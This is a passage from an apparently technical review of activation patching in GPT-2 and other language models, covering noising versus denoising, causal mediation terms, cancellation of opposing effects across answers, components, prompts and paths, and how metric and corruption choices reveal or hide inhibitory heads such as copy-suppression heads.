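| 0.1 | Duplicate token | −0.142 | +0.181 | +0.322 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | −0.828 | +0.021 |

Head 9.6 shows the clearest reversal. It ranks second of the 144 heads under denoising but 142nd under noising, just above the two negative name movers. The 95% confidence intervals are no wider than ±0.06, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. A researcher who used only noising might well conclude that 9.6 is an inhibitor, even though it copies the correct name.

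The earlier path-patching result for this head is consistent with the new one because it measured only the head's direct effect on the logits. Ordinary noising also lets the outputs of heads in layers 10 and 11 change. Those changes probably more than compensate for the loss of head 9.6, though we can't tell from these scores alone which later components are responsible.

The two negative name movers have negative effects under both noising and denoising, so they pass the test that head 9.6 fails. This fits the arithmetic for a component that does the subtraction itself. Together, the two results support calling these heads suppressive more strongly than either could alone, at least when the baseline is prompts about unrelated people.

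Heads 8.6 and 5.5 look like inputs to an AND gate. In a corrupted run that contains neither of the original names, their signal about the repeated name has little to act on. Restoring that signal therefore has almost no effect, and a researcher who used only denoising would miss both heads.

But a positive interaction doesn't always mean an AND gate. Head 10.7 also has a positive interaction, but its effects are negative, so the interaction means that the head does less harm in the clean run than in the corrupted run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the sign of the interaction alone can't distinguish such relationships.

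All of these numbers are averages. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the average effect, so the sign on a single pair can easily differ from the sign in the table.

### Pure and total indirect effects

Medicine has similar reversals. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older ones. Statisticians in such fields developed causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In patching, the prompt is the treatment and the component is the mediator.

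*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease. To find the drug's indirect effect through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug but giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken while on it. If the clean prompt is the treatment, this is denoising, because the mediator takes its treated value while the rest of the system stays untreated.

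One can also start from a treated patient and reduce the aspirin to its untreated level, which corresponds to noising. Robins and Greenland distinguished the two quantities in 1992, and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls them the pure and the total natural indirect effect.

| Patching | Scores | Name after Robins and Greenland | Pearl's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect |
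| Noising | Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ | Total indirect effect | Minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change |

The term "natural indirect effect" can mislead readers because Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention in which it means the total natural indirect effect. Two papers can therefore use the same term for opposite directions of patching.

Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. This is the AND gate. The drug without aspirin does nothing, and neither does aspirin without the drug, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero. Yet the patient recovers with treatment. The whole benefit is interaction:

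Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ = (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + interaction

1 = 0 + 0 + 1.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this framework to language models to study gender bias. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". For the indirect effect, they kept the original prompt and set a neuron to its value on "The man said that". This is a pure indirect effect if the edit from "nurse" to "man" is the treatment. But if the nurse prompt is considered clean because the bias appears there, the same patched run is noising, and it measures the total indirect effect with the sign reversed. Readers therefore can't infer the procedure from the label alone and have to check which prompt was kept.

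Vig and colleagues also tested whether the two directions agreed, by patching attention weights and changing "she" to "he" in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Across all heads and examples, a line relating one direction's effect to the other's had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero. It explained 78% of the variation, so the directions agreed well overall, but individual heads could still differ. The curvature formula predicts such agreement for prompts that differ in one pronoun.

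The denoising effect is "pure" in the sense that it excludes the clean prompt's influence along other routes. It still depends on the corrupted prompt, which supplies the rest of the network's state, so it is no more the component's real effect than the noising effect is. Swapping the labels of the two prompts swaps the pure and total effects, apart from the sign. Noising is the closer test of a claim that a head suppresses the answer in normal use, because everything else is in its normal state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a finding about the model rather than trying to eliminate it.

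### Combining the two directions

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned the disagreement into a way to classify connections between components. They search for a circuit by noising and again by denoising, then compare the two lists:

| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
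| Yes | Yes | Additive |

The first test of the idea used toy gates in a one-layer transformer with two heads. When run with noising on an OR gate, two common search methods kept only one of the two inputs, and which one depended on the search order or on random starting values. A third method, which estimates effects from gradients, found neither input.

In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues tested the classification by deleting one or two connections into the same component. Deleting one connection into an AND gate changed the output about as much as deleting two, but deleting one into an OR gate had little effect. For additive gates, deleting two had considerably more effect than deleting one. On the indirect object task, connections into an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles, while those into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same role. For example,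 an induction head needed input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads, but several induction heads could feed the same S-inhibition head.

Chen and colleagues then compared whole circuits with equal numbers of connections on three tasks. Removing a circuit found using both noising and denoising damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone, so the combined circuit had missed less. The combined circuit also varied less between random seeds. But when the circuits had to do the task on their own, the combined one was about as good as the noising one, and Chen and colleagues accept that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate. *CLUE* (2025), on removing knowledge from language models, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), on further training after the initial stage, reuse the method.

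If the noising list is much longer than the denoising list, additive connections that a slightly longer denoising list would have included are misclassified as AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore give both lists the same number of connections, which kept such errors at an acceptable level in their tests.

The method's lack of a NOT gate is a more serious limitation for finding inhibitors. It classifies connections by the size of the shift in output probabilities, ignoring its sign. The component that blocks "Rome" would count as part of an AND gate when the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is not in". The switch in −g·r would count as additive because both noising and denoising it change the output, even though the two effects are −1 and +1 and the interaction is far from zero. Keeping the signs would distinguish the switch from an additive component, but it would not identify the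 blocking component as an inhibitor, because that component's noising effect is +1, like that of any other input to an AND gate.

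## How one score can hide opposing effects

A patching result is usually one number, summed over answers, the components in the patch, prompts, and the routes from a component to the output. Opposite effects can cancel in any of these sums, and keeping the sign of the result doesn't reveal the cancellation.

### Across answers

Suppose a component lowers the logits of both "Mary" and "John" by 3 and changes nothing else. Its effect on the logit difference is −3 − (−3) = 0, but its effect on the output can be large. For example, suppose that with the component running, "Mary" (the correct answer) has a logit of 5, "John" has a logit of 3, and all other tokens together have as much probability as a single token with a logit of 4. The probability of "Mary" is then 66.5%. Zero-ablating the component raises the two names' logits to 8 and 6, which raises the probability of "Mary" to 86.7%. The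 component therefore lowers the probability of the correct answer by about 20 percentage points, and that probability goes to tokens that the logit difference doesn't include.

Researchers often want this cancellation. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logit of every name. The head affects the output but doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John", so the subtraction cancels its effect. The subtraction also cancels the effect of a head that lowers every name's logit.

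The researcher's choice of wrong answer determines which effects cancel. The component above has an effect of −3 when measured as "Mary" minus "them". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that the chosen wrong answer may not be meaningful when a prompt has several plausible completions, giving the indirect object task as an example.

### Across components

If one head has an effect of +3, another has −2.9, and the effects add, patching both gives 0.1. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units and moving to smaller ones, which saves time but can miss heads that cancel like this. In GPT-2 small, name mover 10.0 and negative name mover 10.7 are in the same layer, so patching that layer's whole attention output adds their effects.

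The same cancellation makes it hard to judge a circuit. Suppose a model scores 3 because its supportive components add 6 and its suppressive ones subtract 3. A circuit with half the supportive strength and none of the suppressive components also scores 3, so it appears to recover the model's score perfectly. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes measuring recovery of the logit difference as standard practice, and notes that a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's.

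*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes ACDC, a program that searches for circuits. One of the paper's tasks was to predict variable names in the documentation of Python functions. The full model's average logit difference was 0.48, while a circuit with 258 of its 1,377 connections scored 0.58. By that score the circuit was better than the model it was meant to explain, but its outputs were clearly different from the model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if the two are identical, was 0.33.

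### Across prompts

A component with an effect of +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half has an average effect of zero. The head that leaned towards "True" in the earlier example behaved this way under zero ablation, apart from a small constant effect. Kramár and colleagues measure the problem with a cancellation ratio:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|.

The ratio is 0 if every effect has the same sign and 1 if the positive and negative effects cancel completely. If the effect is +2 on three quarters of the prompts and −2 on the rest, it is 0.5. Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio on 120 pairs of indirect object prompts for Pythia, a family of open language models, and reported that effects often cancel across prompts.

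They therefore take the size of each effect before averaging, which gives 2 in the first example instead of 0. This suits their aim of finding important components, but it discards the sign. It also makes noise look like an effect, since a component that moves the score by +0.1 or −0.1 at random still averages 0.1 no matter how many prompts the researcher adds.

### Across paths

A component can directly lower an answer's logit while also causing later components to raise it. If the direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect is +1, the total is zero, and ordinary patching shows no effect. The indirect effect probably outweighed the direct one in head 9.6, the name mover with a negative effect under noising.

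Kramár and colleagues encountered this problem while testing attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate every component's effect without a separate run for each. Suppose a component has a direct effect of −10 and an indirect effect of +11, for a total of +1. If the method underestimates the indirect effect by 9%, the estimated total is almost zero and the search misses the component. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. When the blocked layer is on one of the two routes, the direct and indirect effects no longer cancel.

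To check that cancellation caused the most serious misses that GradDrop corrected, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The neurons were in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and were tested on one pair of prompts about cities and countries. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, while the median among components with any direct effect was 0.77. A ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effect opposed the direct one and was at least 11.2 times as large as the total effect.

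Heimersheim and Nanda contrast two mechanisms that can produce the same total effect. In the first, a component affects the output only through a later component. In the second, it affects the output directly, while the later component reads its signal and amplifies or cancels it. Ordinary patching can't tell these apart, but path patching can, because only the second has a direct path from the component to the output.

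### The same problem in statistics

Studies of people have run into this cancellation for decades. In a standard example, more intelligent workers on an assembly line make fewer errors, but they also get bored more easily, and boredom causes errors. Let c′ be the direct effect of intelligence on errors, a the effect of intelligence on boredom, and b the effect of boredom on errors with intelligence held fixed. In a linear model,

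total effect = c′ + ab.

With c′ = −1, a = 2 and b = 0.5, the total effect is −1 + 1 = 0, so a study that recorded only intelligence and errors would find no relationship. Statisticians call this inconsistent mediation or a suppression effect. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000) point out in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* that all three effects are calculated the same way, as the change in the relationship between two variables when a third is added to the analysis. An ordinary mediator weakens the relationship, but adding boredom here strengthens it from 0 to −1.

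"Suppression" has a different meaning in this literature. A statistical suppressor hides a relationship between two other variables, but it doesn't have to lower anything.

*CRP and SAA1 Haplotypes Are Associated with Both C-Reactive Protein and Serum Amyloid A Levels* (2016) found this pattern in real data on two blood proteins that rise with inflammation. Variants of the SAA1 gene were associated with the level of serum amyloid A, which had a positive effect on the level of C-reactive protein. The total effects of four sets of variants on C-reactive protein were −0.002, −0.006, −0.006 and 0.054, none of them statistically significant. The direct and mediated effects were both larger than the total effects, similar in size and opposite in sign.

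A total near zero can result from opposing effects or from no effect, so each path needs its own evidence. *The complex relationship between the digital divide, social capital, and mental health among older adults* (2025) explains a null result by opposing direct and indirect paths. But its direct paths from physical access to technology and from usage are not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.055 and 0.085), which makes the explanation less secure.

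Patching has an advantage over such studies. MacKinnon and colleagues note that mediation and confounding are statistically identical, so a researcher can only tell them apart using background knowledge. In a transformer, the researcher knows the order of the layers and can change one route while holding the others fixed.

### Damage that looks like recovery

The logit difference can rise even though no part of the correct answer has recovered. Suppose the corrupted Louvre run gives "Paris" a logit of 10 and "Rome" a logit of 6, for a score (Rome minus Paris) of −4, and the clean Colosseum run scores 4. A patch disrupts the corrupted run and flattens its output, lowering the logits to 7 and 5 and raising the score to −2. By the usual measure, the patch has restored a quarter of the 8-point gap, even though the logit of "Rome" fell. If the damage made every token's logit equal, the score would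 be 0 and the patch would appear to restore half of the gap.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive and advise checking the individual answers. They list probability and log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) as free of the problem. This holds for severe damage, since a uniform output over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give "Rome" a probability of only 0.002%. Milder damage can make these scores misleading too. If all the other tokens together contribute as much to the softmax total as one token with a logit of 7, both before and after the patch, the probability of "Rome" rises from 1.7% to 6.3% only because the logit for "Paris" has fallen so much.

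This kind of damage raises the logit difference in a corrupted run and lowers it in a clean run. The component therefore looks supportive under both denoising and noising, and the damage may hide a real suppressive effect.

### Comparing the scores

The scores can give different results even for very simple components. The next table uses the clean run from the first example, with "Mary" at 5, "John" at 3 and many other tokens at a combined 4. Each column shows one component's effect measured against zero.

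| Score | Lowers both names by 3 | Raises "Mary" by 1 | Lowers "John" by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Logit of "Mary" | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.26 | +0.45 | +0.14 |
| Probability of "Mary" | −20.2 points | +24.3 points | +8.9 points |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The logit difference gives the last two components the same effect, although one promotes the correct answer and the other suppresses a rival. The single logit separates them but doesn't measure the suppression. Accuracy doesn't change for any of the three components, because "Mary" remains the top prediction throughout. The divergence detects all three but doesn't show that the first works against the correct answer.

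| Score | Does it keep the sign? | Does it saturate? | Does it mix promotion with suppression of rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | No | Yes, for the chosen wrong answer only |
| Single logit | Yes, but adding a constant to every logit changes it | No | No |
| Log-probability | Yes | Near a probability of 1 | Yes, for all rivals |
| Probability | Yes, but small effects vanish near 0 and 1 | At both ends | Yes, for all rivals |
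| Accuracy | Only if the patch changes whether the top answer is correct | Yes, away from that threshold | Yes |
| KL divergence from the clean output | No | No, but it is insensitive to small changes | Yes, along with every other change |

Because probability saturates, Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. When the probability is already near zero, it has so little room to fall that it can miss negative heads altogether. Accuracy can also exaggerate an effect, because the one component that happens to push the answer over the threshold can get all the credit for the combined effect of many.

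Researchers sometimes deliberately combine promotion and suppression in one score. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) studied multiple-choice questions with four options and measured the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four. It used this measure because some components may support the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones. However, the score doesn't distinguish this effect from raising the correct option's logit.

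### Logit difference or divergence

The logit difference is useful because it is linear, isolates a choice between two answers, and keeps the sign. Heimersheim and Nanda still recommend computing other scores alongside it, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. The weakness of the logit difference is that a search that maximizes it favors leaving inhibitors out, because removing an inhibitor raises the score.

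Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence for their search. If P(t) is the full model's probability for token t and Q(t) is the circuit's, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t)/Q(t)),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. ACDC works backwards from the output. It replaces the activation on one connection at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the divergence rises by less than a set threshold. Removing an inhibitor changes the output distribution, so it counts against the circuit even if it makes the right answer stronger. The method also needs no list of right and wrong answers.

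On the indirect object task, searches that maximised the logit difference did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. Some of the small circuits they produced reached logit differences above 15, while the full model scored 4.11. Searches that used divergence found the negative heads, but only at very low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 connections. These included some between the two negative heads, but also involved many heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented.

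Conmy and colleagues found that the search is unstable when it keeps the logit difference but aims for a circuit that matches the model's score instead of exceeding it. When the circuit's score is above the target, the search discards supportive components that it would keep if the score were below the target. The result then depends on the order in which the program visits the connections.

They also compared the recovered circuits with the published one, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ACDC scored 0.869 with divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference. But another method, which ranks components by gradients, did slightly better with the logit difference (0.836) than with divergence (0.789). The published circuit may also be incomplete, so neither comparison shows which score is better in general.

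A drawback of divergence is that it counts every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task. Zhang and Nanda give it a sign by subtracting the patched run's divergence from the corrupted run's, both measured from the clean run, so a positive effect means that the patch moved the output closer to the clean one. A patch can do this by making the correct answer less likely, as can happen when it restores an inhibitor.

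*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how adding a vector to a model's activations changes whether it refuses requests, uses a related signed score. The score is the distance to the corrupted output minus the distance to the clean output. Divergence from the corrupted output alone can rate a connection as important even if it moves the output away from both the clean and corrupted outputs. In that study, the signed score performed much like the logit difference, which the paper kept as its main score.

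### What to report

Papers can show cancellation between answers by reporting the change in each answer's logit alongside the change in the logit difference. The logits should be measured relative to a common reference, such as their average over the vocabulary, because otherwise a patch that shifts them all equally looks like an effect. For a group of components, readers need each component's signed effect and the joint effect, for example +3 and −2.9 for two components and 0.1 for the pair. If the joint effect is far from the sum of the individual effects, the components also interact.

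When a score averages over prompts, it is best to report a histogram of the signed effects or, failing that, the share of negative effects and their average size. If the average is zero because the effect is +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, there is reason to look for what distinguishes the two groups.

To separate effects that follow different paths, a researcher has to measure the direct effect on its own. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* does this in the corrupted run by replacing the component's output in the residual stream with its clean output just before the final rescaling, so the change doesn't affect any later component. Subtracting this direct effect from the total gives the indirect effect, but that is still a sum over many routes. One of the neurons that Kramár and colleagues recovered with GradDrop had no direct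 effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes. A researcher would have to patch those routes one at a time to find it.

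## Experiments that vary the corrupted prompt

Wang and colleagues found the negative name movers in 2022 by path patching each head's direct path to the logits with activations from prompts that had three unrelated names. Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 greatly raised the logit difference, on average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

In a second test, which needed no corrupted prompt, Wang and colleagues used the model's weights to calculate what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. For the three name movers, that name was among the five most strongly raised tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They repeated the test on the negative name movers with the sign of the weights reversed, and the name was in the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. These two heads therefore almost always lower the name they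 attend to, which is good evidence that their sign does not come only from the three-name prompts.

To remove whole heads, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, again averaging over the three-name prompts. An average over ordinary indirect object prompts would have kept whatever those prompts share, including the fact that one name repeats, which the model needs for the task. They averaged each template separately because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

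Relative to this reference, the circuit without its two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had a logit difference of 4.07 when every head outside the circuit was held at its mean. Restoring only 10.7 lowered the logit difference to 3.13, an effect of −0.94, and restoring only 11.10 lowered it to 3.27, an effect of −0.80.

The same paper has an early example of varying the corrupted prompt. The S-inhibition heads pass on two facts about the repeated name, namely which name it is and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched all four heads from prompts that changed one fact, both or neither, and measured the logit difference:

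| Position signal | Original name | Random name | Names exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Inverted | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

The effect of the four heads is 3.55 minus the value in the table, so it ranges from 1.10 when only the name is random to 6.71 when both signals are reversed. The heads are supportive in every case, but the size of the effect varies sixfold with the source of the patch.

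### Swapped names and random noise

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared two common ways of corrupting a prompt and found that the choice can also change the sign of a head's effect. They used denoising on 500 indirect object prompts and corrupted only the second "John". One version replaced it with "Mary", which gives an ordinary prompt whose answer is "John". The other kept the word but added Gaussian noise to the vector that encodes it, scaled to three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors.

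They then restored the clean output of one head at a time. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. A few very large effects increase the standard deviation and make it harder for other heads to qualify, so an undetected head may still have a real effect.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the test with three scores: logit difference, probability and KL divergence.

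| Head | Role | Result with a swapped name | Result under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Duplicate token | Not detected | Negative by probability and KL divergence |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | Not detected | Positive by logit difference and probability |
| 5.5 | Induction | Positive by all three scores | Positive by all three scores |
| 7.9 and 8.6 | S-inhibition | Positive by all three scores | Positive by all three scores |
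| 8.10 | S-inhibition | Positive by all three scores | Positive by logit difference only |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Positive by all three scores | Positive by logit difference only |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | Negative by all three scores | Negative by all three scores |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | Negative by logit difference and KL divergence | Negative by all three scores |

Every detected head belongs to the published circuit, but head 0.10 has the wrong sign under noise. Wang and colleagues had classified it as a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head, because at the second "John" it attends to the first one but also somewhat to the words in between. When they removed it from the circuit together with the other two duplicate-token heads, the logit difference was 0.60. Putting 0.10 back raised the logit difference by 1.06, to 1.66. Under noise, two of the three scores flag 0.10 as harmful,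 and the third, logit difference, gives it a negative effect too small to count as a detection. With swapped names, no score flags it.

### Why noise might reverse the sign of head 0.10

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy vector directly, and under noise it largely stops attending to the first "John".

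The name movers, which come much later in the network, gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts. With swapped names, the pattern was the same except that the two names had traded roles. Under noise, these heads gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John".

By itself, this split is weak evidence of disruption. If noise only hid which name repeats, we would expect a roughly even split, because the name movers would lack the information that normally favors one name over the other.

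A second, more convincing experiment restored the clean output of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the wrong name. This should supply the information missing from the corrupted run. The normalised logit difference, where 1 is full recovery, rose to 1.04 when the corrupted prompt used swapped names. It reached only 0.49 when the corruption was noise, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. The noise had therefore disrupted something besides the missing information.

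This still does not fully explain the sign of head 0.10's effect. In denoising, the corrupted run supplies both the value being replaced and the rest of the network's state, and noise makes both abnormal. The head's disrupted output might favour "Mary", or its normal output might have an unusual influence on disrupted later layers. Patching the noisy output of 0.10 into an otherwise clean run would help distinguish these possibilities. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

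Noise caused a similar problem in a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to "45", the effect of head 6.1 was negative by logit difference but positive by probability and KL divergence. When they replaced "45" with "01" instead, head 6.1 did not stand out on any of the three scores.

The direction in which noise biases results varies, so researchers can't simply correct for it. For facts about landmarks and other subjects in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle feed-forward layers two to five times as high as swapping subjects did. For addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, swapping numbers produced the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four.

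Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words whenever a suitable replacement exists, since the model then processes text similar to its training data. But a swap can also hide components. In the experiment, duplicate-token head 3.0 is detected only under noise, probably because the swapped prompt still contains a repeated name. The part of the head's output that depends only on some name being repeated is the same in both runs, so it cancels in a − b. Wang and colleagues avoided averaging over indirect object prompts for much the same reason.

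### The probability floor

Head 11.10 goes undetected only when the corrupted prompt has a swapped name and the score is probability. The average probability of "Mary" in that corrupted run is 0.03. Restoring an inhibitor can't lower this probability below zero, so no head can have an average effect below −0.03.

The average effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the cut-off for a negative detection was 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. To be detected as negative, a head had to lower the average probability from 0.03 to 0.003. Head 11.10 was not detected, although its effect of −0.022 lowered the probability to 0.008, removing nearly three quarters of what remained.

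The problem depends on how thoroughly the corruption removes the answer:

| Corrupted prompt | Probability of "Mary" | Negative name movers found by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the second "John" | 0.13 | 10.7 and 11.10 |
| "Mary" in place of the second "John" | 0.03 | 10.7 |
| Three unrelated names | 0.0005 | Neither |

With three unrelated names, the logit difference still detects both heads because, unlike probability, it has no lower limit. A researcher who used only probability would find or miss an inhibitor depending on the corrupted prompt, even though the inhibitor's clean output is the same each time. Noising avoids this problem because it starts from the clean run, where the probability of "Mary" is about 0.48 and can rise when a patch removes an inhibitor.

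Newer work still uses changes in probability to determine the sign of an effect. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes produce a word after being told to avoid it. The researchers patched activations from a run without the instruction into a run with it, one layer at a time. If the word became less likely, they concluded that the layer normally suppresses it. In about half of their 250 prompts, the instruction had worked, so the word was presumably already unlikely and patching a suppressive layer could have lowered its probability very little.

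### Changing the other names

In the experiments on the second "John", no combination of corruption and score detected two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. Zhang and Nanda then kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Corruption of the first two names | Score | Negative heads | Positive heads |
|---|---|---|---|
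| Unrelated names | Logit difference | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Unrelated names | Probability | None | 9.9 |
| Unrelated names | KL divergence | None | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Noise | Probability | None | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Noise | KL divergence | None | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

All three name movers now appear in five of the six rows, and the S-inhibition heads no longer appear. The new prompt changes which names are available to copy, so the experiment identifies the heads that copy them. Restoring the S-inhibition signal in such a run can direct the name movers to a position, but the names in the prompt are unrelated, so there is no "Mary" there to copy.

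Patching with the two sets of prompts therefore finds different parts of the same circuit. The choice of prompts also affects how well a score detects inhibitors. KL divergence found both negative heads when the corruption changed the second "John", but neither with these prompts.

Zhang and Nanda advise trying several corruptions when a prompt has more than one important word. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, does this by design. It treats the corrupted prompt as defining the task, and uses one set of prompts that changes the correct option's symbol and another that changes its content.

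### Ordinary text as the comparison

In the indirect object task, the correct answer is always a name that has already appeared in the prompt. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 10.7 on ordinary text, where this is often not so. They found that one rule, copy suppression, describes most of its behaviour:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that has already appeared.
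2. Head 10.7 attends to that earlier appearance.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

In "All's fair in love and war", the earlier layers predict "love" after "and". Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" as the top prediction. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that without the head, the model predicts "love and love". In the indirect object task, the predicted repeat is "Mary", which is the correct answer, so the head lowers the correct answer's logit.

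McDougall and colleagues tested the rule on OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data. They first looked at the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its total benefit. In a sample of these, 80% fitted the three steps.

Next they examined the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. When the model predicts a token, the head attends most strongly to an earlier appearance of the same token in 95.7% of cases.

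Finally, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They measured the KL divergence from the original model and compared it with the divergence after mean ablation of the whole head:

share explained = 1 − divergence with copy suppression kept / divergence with the head ablated = 76.9%.

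The 76.9% figure depends on how the effect is scored. The part they kept accounted for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when they counted the size of every change regardless of sign. The same kind of ablation also preserved over half of the effect of many other heads, though none scored as high as head 10.7. The 76.9% is therefore less distinctive than it seems, but the evidence from the weights supports the same conclusion.

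On ordinary text, ablating head 10.7 raises the average loss, which is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. The head is therefore supportive there, while on indirect object prompts it is suppressive. A short calculation shows how one rule can have both effects. Suppose the model gives a repeated token probability q, and that token is the right answer in a fraction r of such cases. If the head lowers its logit by a small amount δ, the log-probability of the right answer changes by about

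- −δ(1 − q) when the repeated token is right
- +δq when it is wrong.

The average change is

−rδ(1 − q) + (1 − r)δq = δ(q − r).

The head helps when the model is overconfident about repeats, meaning q is greater than r. If q = 0.6 and r = 0.4, the average effect is +0.2δ. In the indirect object task, the repeated token "Mary" is always right, so r = 1. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 0.49, so the effect is about −0.51δ. The head does the same thing in both cases, but the predicted repeat is right more often in the second.

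The range of prompts is therefore also a baseline. Two researchers could ablate the same head in the same way, use the same score, and still report opposite signs because one averages over web text and the other over sentences about John and Mary. The effect also varies considerably within web text. McDougall and colleagues found that the head worsened almost as many predictions as it improved, although its average effect is beneficial.

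Their calibration results fit the calculation. Head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. They caution that this may be a side effect rather than the reason training produced the head. It may instead have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers.

Copy suppression also explains the head's behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. The correct prediction there is the token that came next in the first pass, and head 10.7 suppresses that token more than any other head in GPT-2 small does. A researcher who tested the head on only one task might describe it too narrowly, as working against repeated sequences in this test or against names in the indirect object task.

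Campregher et al. later found the same reversal with true and false statements. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, they studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. Some heads seem to favour the fact, but they apparently do so by suppressing whatever text the model could copy from the prompt. Strengthening these heads can therefore also inhibit correct facts, and the heads appear to promote the truth only when the text available for copying is false.

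It is less clear how far copy suppression explains inhibitors in other models. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that matched the attention pattern most closely were among the three most negative on the indirect object task. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker examples in the Pythia models, but they found no head in a larger model that fitted the rule as closely as head 10.7.

### Character counting in newer models

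Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, apply the idea of suppression to counting letters, a task that language models often fail. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3. Most models were right about a third of the time, as they would be by guessing. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, nearly always answered 1.

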